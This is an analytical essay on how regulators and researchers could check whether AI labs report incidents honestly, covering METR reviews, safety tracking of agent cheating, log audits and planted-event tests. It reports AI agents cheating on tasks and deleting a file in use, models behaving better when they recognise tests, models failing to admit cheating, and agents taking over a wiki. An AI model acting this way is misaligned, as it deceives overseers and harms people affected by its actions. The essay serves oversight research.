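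METR had much wider access for a second assessment, published in November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private wording. The published August report described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

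The public sentence was therefore accurate as a best guess, but it hid how close that guess was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR itself estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. When estimates are this uncertain, a lab can often defend one on either side of a threshold, like the finance chief who could have reported any profit from $1.45 to $1.55 a share.

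Readers cannot properly check METR's estimate either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That explanation is credible, because competitors would value details of how a lab speeds up research. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

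These terms have varied between projects. For METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), published in September, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks and much of the other evidence, and could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. According to Kanehiro Akinai's Japanese news report (2026), Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team in October, and cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Wider access should make it harder for Anthropic to choose what METR sees, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement because no law requires it.

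### Accusations that labs broke their own rules

One lab has been publicly accused of breaching SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, though by a private watchdog rather than the attorney general. In February 2026, the Midas Project made the accusation against OpenAI over its release of GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its published framework required extra protection at that rating against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put that protection in place.

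OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to act autonomously over long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI may always have intended this interpretation, but when it published the explanation, it already knew the model's scores and when it wanted to release the model. A neutral reader would trust the interpretation more if OpenAI had published it before testing the model. An ambiguous framework also gives a company more room to use the Act's good-faith exception.

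The watchdog AI Lab Watch had earlier accused xAI of violating its own safety policy in 2025 by releasing Grok Code Fast 1 soon after publishing the policy, as Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so the release could not have breached the Act.

### What an outside measurement adds

Most public data on model safety come from the developers' own tests, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) noted when Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026. Gray Swan writes its own tests, runs them on models from many companies and publishes every result. It keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

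One test measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Models differed enormously:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
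|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Readers could not have assembled this table from the labs' own reports, because each lab designs its own tests and defines cheating in its own way. A company could also gain a lot by choosing which model to talk about. Among the three Google models, the cheating rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is almost eight times that for Gemini 4 Neon.

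The ranking still depends on Gray Swan's choices. The headline figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model is riskier for a customer whose work resembles the scenario where it cheats. Gray Swan also sells security to companies that use AI, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to risks, though no obvious one in ranking a particular lab first. The tracker covers only models that developers have released, so it cannot replace the internal-use summaries that only Cal OES sees.

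### When a model suspects a test

Candid labs and independent testers share a problem that accountants do not have, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Suppose two models each cheat in 10% of real tasks, but in only 1% of tasks that they take to be tests. The first recognises 90% of tests and the second 20%:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating in real use | 10% | 10% |
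| Tests it recognises | 90% | 20% |
| Cheating that testers measure | 1.9% | 8.2% |

The first model looks more than four times safer because it is better at spotting tests. Keeping the test questions private does not solve this, since a model can recognise that a situation is artificial even if it has never seen it before.

In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), METR's main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. Anthropic listed the same problem as a limitation in its August report. The disclosure is honest, but readers cannot tell from it how far to adjust the scores.

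Asking a model whether it cheated does not help much either. In experiments by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. Testers therefore need records of what a model did, and labs hold most of them. Records of real work are preferable because the model then has fewer signs that it is being tested.

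## How to tell managed reports from honest ones

Records of real work could also help a regulator judge whether a lab's incident reports are complete. A regulator or researcher can find out what a lab has left out only by comparing its reports with evidence the lab does not control, such as victims' accounts or a random sample of its logs. Several such tests exist, and each can mislead in a different way.

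### Comparing two lists

Suppose a lab files reports on 12 incidents in a year. Victims and independent researchers find 10 incidents at the same lab, and 4 appear on both lists. The lab therefore reported 40% of the incidents that outsiders found. If it reported the same share of all its incidents, its 12 reports are 40% of the total:

*Estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30*

The two lists contain 18 different incidents, so about 12 are on neither. This method, called capture–recapture, comes partly from wildlife biology, where researchers mark some animals and count how many turn up again in a second catch. The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. Three matches between them would give a total of 40 incidents, and five would give 24.

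*Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) applied the method to employers' survey answers and workers' compensation claims in six American states. In Washington State, the survey accounted for 110,312 injuries and the claims for 200,254, with 104,664 on both lists. The estimated total is therefore about 211,000, including about 5,000 injuries on neither list.

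The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This will often be false for AI, because an agent that crashes a website attracts everyone's attention, while an agent that quietly copies a file may attract nobody's. Suppose the lab really had 60 incidents:

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 20 | 40 | 60 |
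| Reported by the lab | 10 (50%) | 2 (5%) | 12 |
| Found by outsiders | 8 (40%) | 2 (5%) | 10 |
| On both lists | 4 | 0.1 | about 4 |

The lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the estimate is still about 30, half the true number. The researcher could not detect the error from the lists alone.

Boden and Ozonoff expected a similar problem, since the same employee may fill in the survey and handle the claims. They estimated that the two sources together captured 84% of injuries in New Mexico if the sources were independent. If appearing in one source made an injury's odds of appearing in the other five times higher, the share fell to 57%. Two lists alone cannot show which figure is right. Boden's later California study, *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, found that the assumption about how the sources were related affected the results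 more than any other it tested.

The available lists of AI incidents have this bias. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the monitor draws on news articles and probably captures only a subset of incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says databases built from news favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures, notes that its counts reflect who publishes. A list drawn from labs' own disclosures is even less suitable, because it will overlap with their reports however many incidents they hide.

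A better second list would come from people who learn of incidents in a different way, such as the operators of the systems that agents enter. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how much this matters. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents and shut down the programs that forwarded their logs, so some entries disappeared, while a separate ledger kept the true count. The estimate drew on three records: two activity logs and a record of what the agents had changed by the end. After Theodoro excluded 23 runs for technical faults, the estimate's 95% range included the true count in 269 of the remaining 277 runs with all three records, but in only 10 with the two activity logs alone, because the same outage had damaged both.

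Researchers must also decide which entries describe the same event. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* puts the wiki episode and the Hugging Face breach in one entry, although a lab might report them separately. In the example, one false match would lower the estimate from 40 to 30. Both lists must also use the same definition of an incident. If 3 of the outsiders' 10 incidents were not legally reportable and the other 7 included all 4 matches, the estimate would fall from 30 to 21.

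Cal OES is well placed to compare developers' reports with the public's, because it receives both. But according to the text of the law on CounselStack, it must review the developers' reports and may choose not to review the public's. Outside researchers cannot make the comparison, because the reports are confidential.

### Auditing a random sample of logs

An inspector could instead read a random sample of a lab's records and look for incidents that the lab should have reported but did not. If 300 relevant records contain none, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all relevant records contain an unreported incident. If the true share were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). When a sample contains no unreported incidents, the upper limit on that share is about 3 divided by the number of records sampled. If the inspector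 finds one unreported incident in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

If up to 1% of records contain unreported incidents, that means up to 30 among 3,000 security alerts, but up to 100,000 among 10 million agent sessions. The inspector should therefore concentrate on records where incidents are likely, such as alerts that staff closed without filing a report. A lab with poor monitoring produces few alerts, however, so the inspector also needs a sample of sessions that raised none. To show that fewer than one in 100,000 of these sessions contains an unreported incident, the inspector would have to check about 300,000 and find none, which would require software. If the software caught 80% of incidents, the inspector would need about 375,000 sessions for the same assurance.

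None of this is possible unless the lab has kept the records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what developers should keep for investigators, including:

- everything that went into and came out of the model, including its written reasoning, and what it did with tools such as web browsers;
- the inputs and outputs of the software around the model, such as safety filters;
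- times, anonymised user and session identifiers, and the exact version of the model;
- a record of what changed between versions.

They also recommend secure access to the model itself, so that investigators can rerun an incident. These records help explain why an agent misbehaved. To judge whether a lab reported honestly, an inspector would also need its alerts, the messages staff exchanged about them, and its reasons for deciding that an event was not reportable. The inspector must be able to search the lab's systems and draw the sample, because the 1% limit is not valid if the lab draws it.

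Labs may also delete records too soon. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. If a lab applied a 30-day limit to its own tests, records from July would be gone by late September, when Anthropic detected its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Keeping everything for years would be expensive and bad for users' privacy, so Ezell and colleagues suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money.

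A log can also be genuine but incomplete. As Theodoro points out, tamper protection can prove that nobody altered an entry, but not that the log includes every action. If entries are missing, a clean sample would give false assurance. The inspector can look for missing entries by comparing the log with other traces, such as files an agent changed or another company's record of the agent's visits.

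### Planting events

With staged incidents, the inspector knows the true number in advance. Suppose an inspector secretly plants 20 harmless incidents at a lab over a year and then examines what happened to each:

| Stage | Events | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 20 | |
| Detected | 14 | 70% |
| Classed as reportable | 7 | 50% |
| Filed | 6 | 86% |

Planting incidents measures each of the three shares in the reporting-count formula separately. The lab filed 6 of the 20 planted incidents, or 30%. If it also filed 30% of its real ones, 12 real reports would imply 40 real incidents. But 20 planted incidents are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% range for the filing rate is about 12% to 54%, which implies between 22 and 101 real incidents.

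The test is better at showing where reporting fails. If a lab files reports on only 6 planted incidents because it detected only those 6, its monitoring is poor, but if it detected 19, it has a problem with classification or honesty, and its internal messages may show which.

The planted incidents must resemble the real ones that matter. Staff may readily report a trivial fault but hesitate to report one that would embarrass a senior manager or delay a launch, so some of the planted incidents should look embarrassing. They must also be safe, so a few people at the lab may have to know about them, and those people could warn their colleagues. The agents involved might recognise the situation as artificial, as they sometimes recognise safety tests.

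The test would be difficult under California's definition, because an inspector cannot stage a death or a billion-dollar loss, and a staged deception might fall under the exemption for evaluations. GovAI recommends that reporting laws also cover near misses, and the test would suit such a law.

### Delays and suspicious timing

A lab can follow the rules and still choose a convenient moment to report. To detect this, a researcher needs to know when each incident happened and when the lab discovered and reported it, as well as the dates of the lab's launches, funding rounds and share offerings.

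Suppose a lab launches four models in a year and files 12 incident reports. The two weeks after each launch make up 8 of the year's 52 weeks, so about two of the reports should fall in those weeks by chance. The probability of six or more falling there by chance is about 1 in 190. If six do, the lab may have held reports back until after the launches, but it may also have found more incidents because millions of people had just started using a new model.

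Discovery dates help separate these explanations. If the lab discovered most of the six incidents after the launches, new users are the more likely cause. If it discovered them before the launches and took 14 days to file instead of its usual four, it probably held the reports back, though it would still have met California's 15-day deadline.

California requires a report to include the date of the incident, but not the date the lab discovered it. Even where a regulator asks for the discovery date, the lab supplies it, so an inspector should check it against the first alert or staff message about the event. New York's 72-hour deadline may allow a much longer delay. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the period as starting when the developer determines that an incident occurred. If so, a lab could spend three weeks deciding and still file on time.

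Researchers may also find a suspicious pattern by chance if they test for many. If they test ten kinds of date, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. They should therefore choose the dates and the length of the window before they see the reports.

### Shocks that expose hidden cases

Sometimes an outside event subjects one group of companies to unusual scrutiny. If that group had behaved like the rest, the extra cases that emerge show how much normally stays hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) applies this method to the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Arthur Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and those auditors, journalists and investors betting against the companies' shares all had strong reasons to look for old problems.

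The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so fear of the new scrutiny could not have prevented it. Their results imply that about 14.4% of the former Andersen clients had to correct their accounts for something worse than a clerical error, compared with 4.9% of the others. If the scrutiny exposed every case among Andersen's clients, the normal chance of detection is:

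*4.9% ÷ 14.4% = 34%*

Combining these corrections with frauds that auditors had exposed, Dyck and colleagues estimated that 33% of corporate frauds are detected, with a 95% range of 24% to 45%. In an average year, about 3.4% of large American companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 33% implies that about 10% were committing fraud, detected or not, with a range of 7% to 14%. The detected frauds are alleged, because the companies settled out of court and nobody proved intent.

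The estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of misconduct or its likelihood and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse before Andersen collapsed, despite Enron. Rates of detected misconduct were also similar in 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. If the new auditors missed some cases, the true share of fraud that stays hidden is higher than two-thirds.

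A researcher could try the same with AI. Suppose a court opens the records of a contractor that runs tests for several labs. Investigators find incidents in 12 of its 200 tests (6%), while only 16 of 800 similar tests elsewhere (2%) had led to a known incident. The normal chance that an incident becomes known would then be about a third.

The breach at Hugging Face would not serve as such a shock. OpenAI came under scrutiny because of what its agents had done, so its other tests may not be typical. Anthropic and Meta also publicised incidents soon afterwards, which would narrow the gap between the companies and make hidden cases look rarer than they are. There are too few frontier labs to compare companies, so researchers would have to compare tests or products.

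### Which results would favour each view

The three views predict different results:

| Test | Labs manage their reports | Enforcement works | Protection works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lists | Outsiders keep finding damaging incidents that labs did not file | Labs file more of these after inspections or fines begin | Labs file more of these after a safe harbour begins |
| Log audit | Doubtful cases nearly always go the lab's way | Missed cases fall, including in areas nobody has yet audited | Staff record more of their own mistakes when they cannot be punished |
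| Planted events | Labs detect embarrassing events but do not file them | The share filed rises with the chance of a check | The share filed rises when reporting is safe |
| Delays | Reports wait until after launches | Delays shrink after the first penalty for lateness | Delays shrink when early reporting earns protection |
| Shocks | Hidden cases are worse than reported ones | Few hidden cases emerge where inspections were frequent | Few hidden cases emerge where reports were protected |

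The test for bunching could add to this if a law set a threshold that enough incidents fell near.

Some results would support none of the three, for instance if a lab missed most planted events but promptly filed every one it detected.

To test the predictions about enforcement and protection, regulators would have to measure reporting before and after each new policy, and introduce fines and safe harbours at different times to separate their effects. They would also need enough cases to distinguish a real effect from chance. If a lab filed 6 of 20 planted incidents before a safe harbour began and 12 of 20 afterwards, filing would have doubled, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

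### What 2027 could reveal

California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on the same day. For the first time, a lab may have to describe the same incident to several states by different deadlines.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for a New York report as California requires. If a lab files in New York on day 3 and in California on day 15, officials could compare the two accounts. New details in the second would suggest that the investigation had progressed. If the second left out an awkward fact from the first, officials could ask why. They could also ask about an incident filed in only one state, since the definitions are so similar.

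Officials can do this only if they share the reports. California's law lets them pass reports to "appropriate state agencies" but does not specify whether those include agencies in other states.

A rise in reports during 2027 would be hard to interpret. The federal task force's advice to limit liability for 12 months dates from November 2026, and New York's fines begin less than two months later. More reports could therefore reflect the liability limits, the fines or more incidents. To separate these causes, an official would need to know when each agency adopted the federal advice and which companies it covered.

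Outsiders won't be able to run most of these tests on California's summary, because it will be anonymised and aggregated. They can't match incidents with another list without descriptions, or look for clusters around launches without dates and company names. A total of 12 could mean four reports from each of three labs, which might suggest a common standard. It could also mean ten from one lab and one from each of the others, which might mean that the first lab is unusually dangerous or unusually candid.

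Totals also don't account for how much people use AI. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, regards this as a basic flaw in incident reporting. If reports rise from 12 to 18 while the use of agents triples, reports per use fall by half. Even that would not show that agents had become safer, because the number of reports also depends on how willing people are to report, as Mengesha and colleagues note.

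New York may publish more. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the governor's office said before the legislature's final amendment that the new oversight unit would issue annual public reports on developers' compliance. If those reports name companies, researchers could at least compare a lab's filings with outsiders' findings about that lab.

Cal OES could make its summary more useful without naming anyone. It could publish how many incidents developers reported, how many the public reported and how many both reported. It could also publish the typical delay between discovery and filing, but it would have to start asking developers when they discovered each incident. Because there are only a few labs, it might have to combine several years of data to keep them anonymous.
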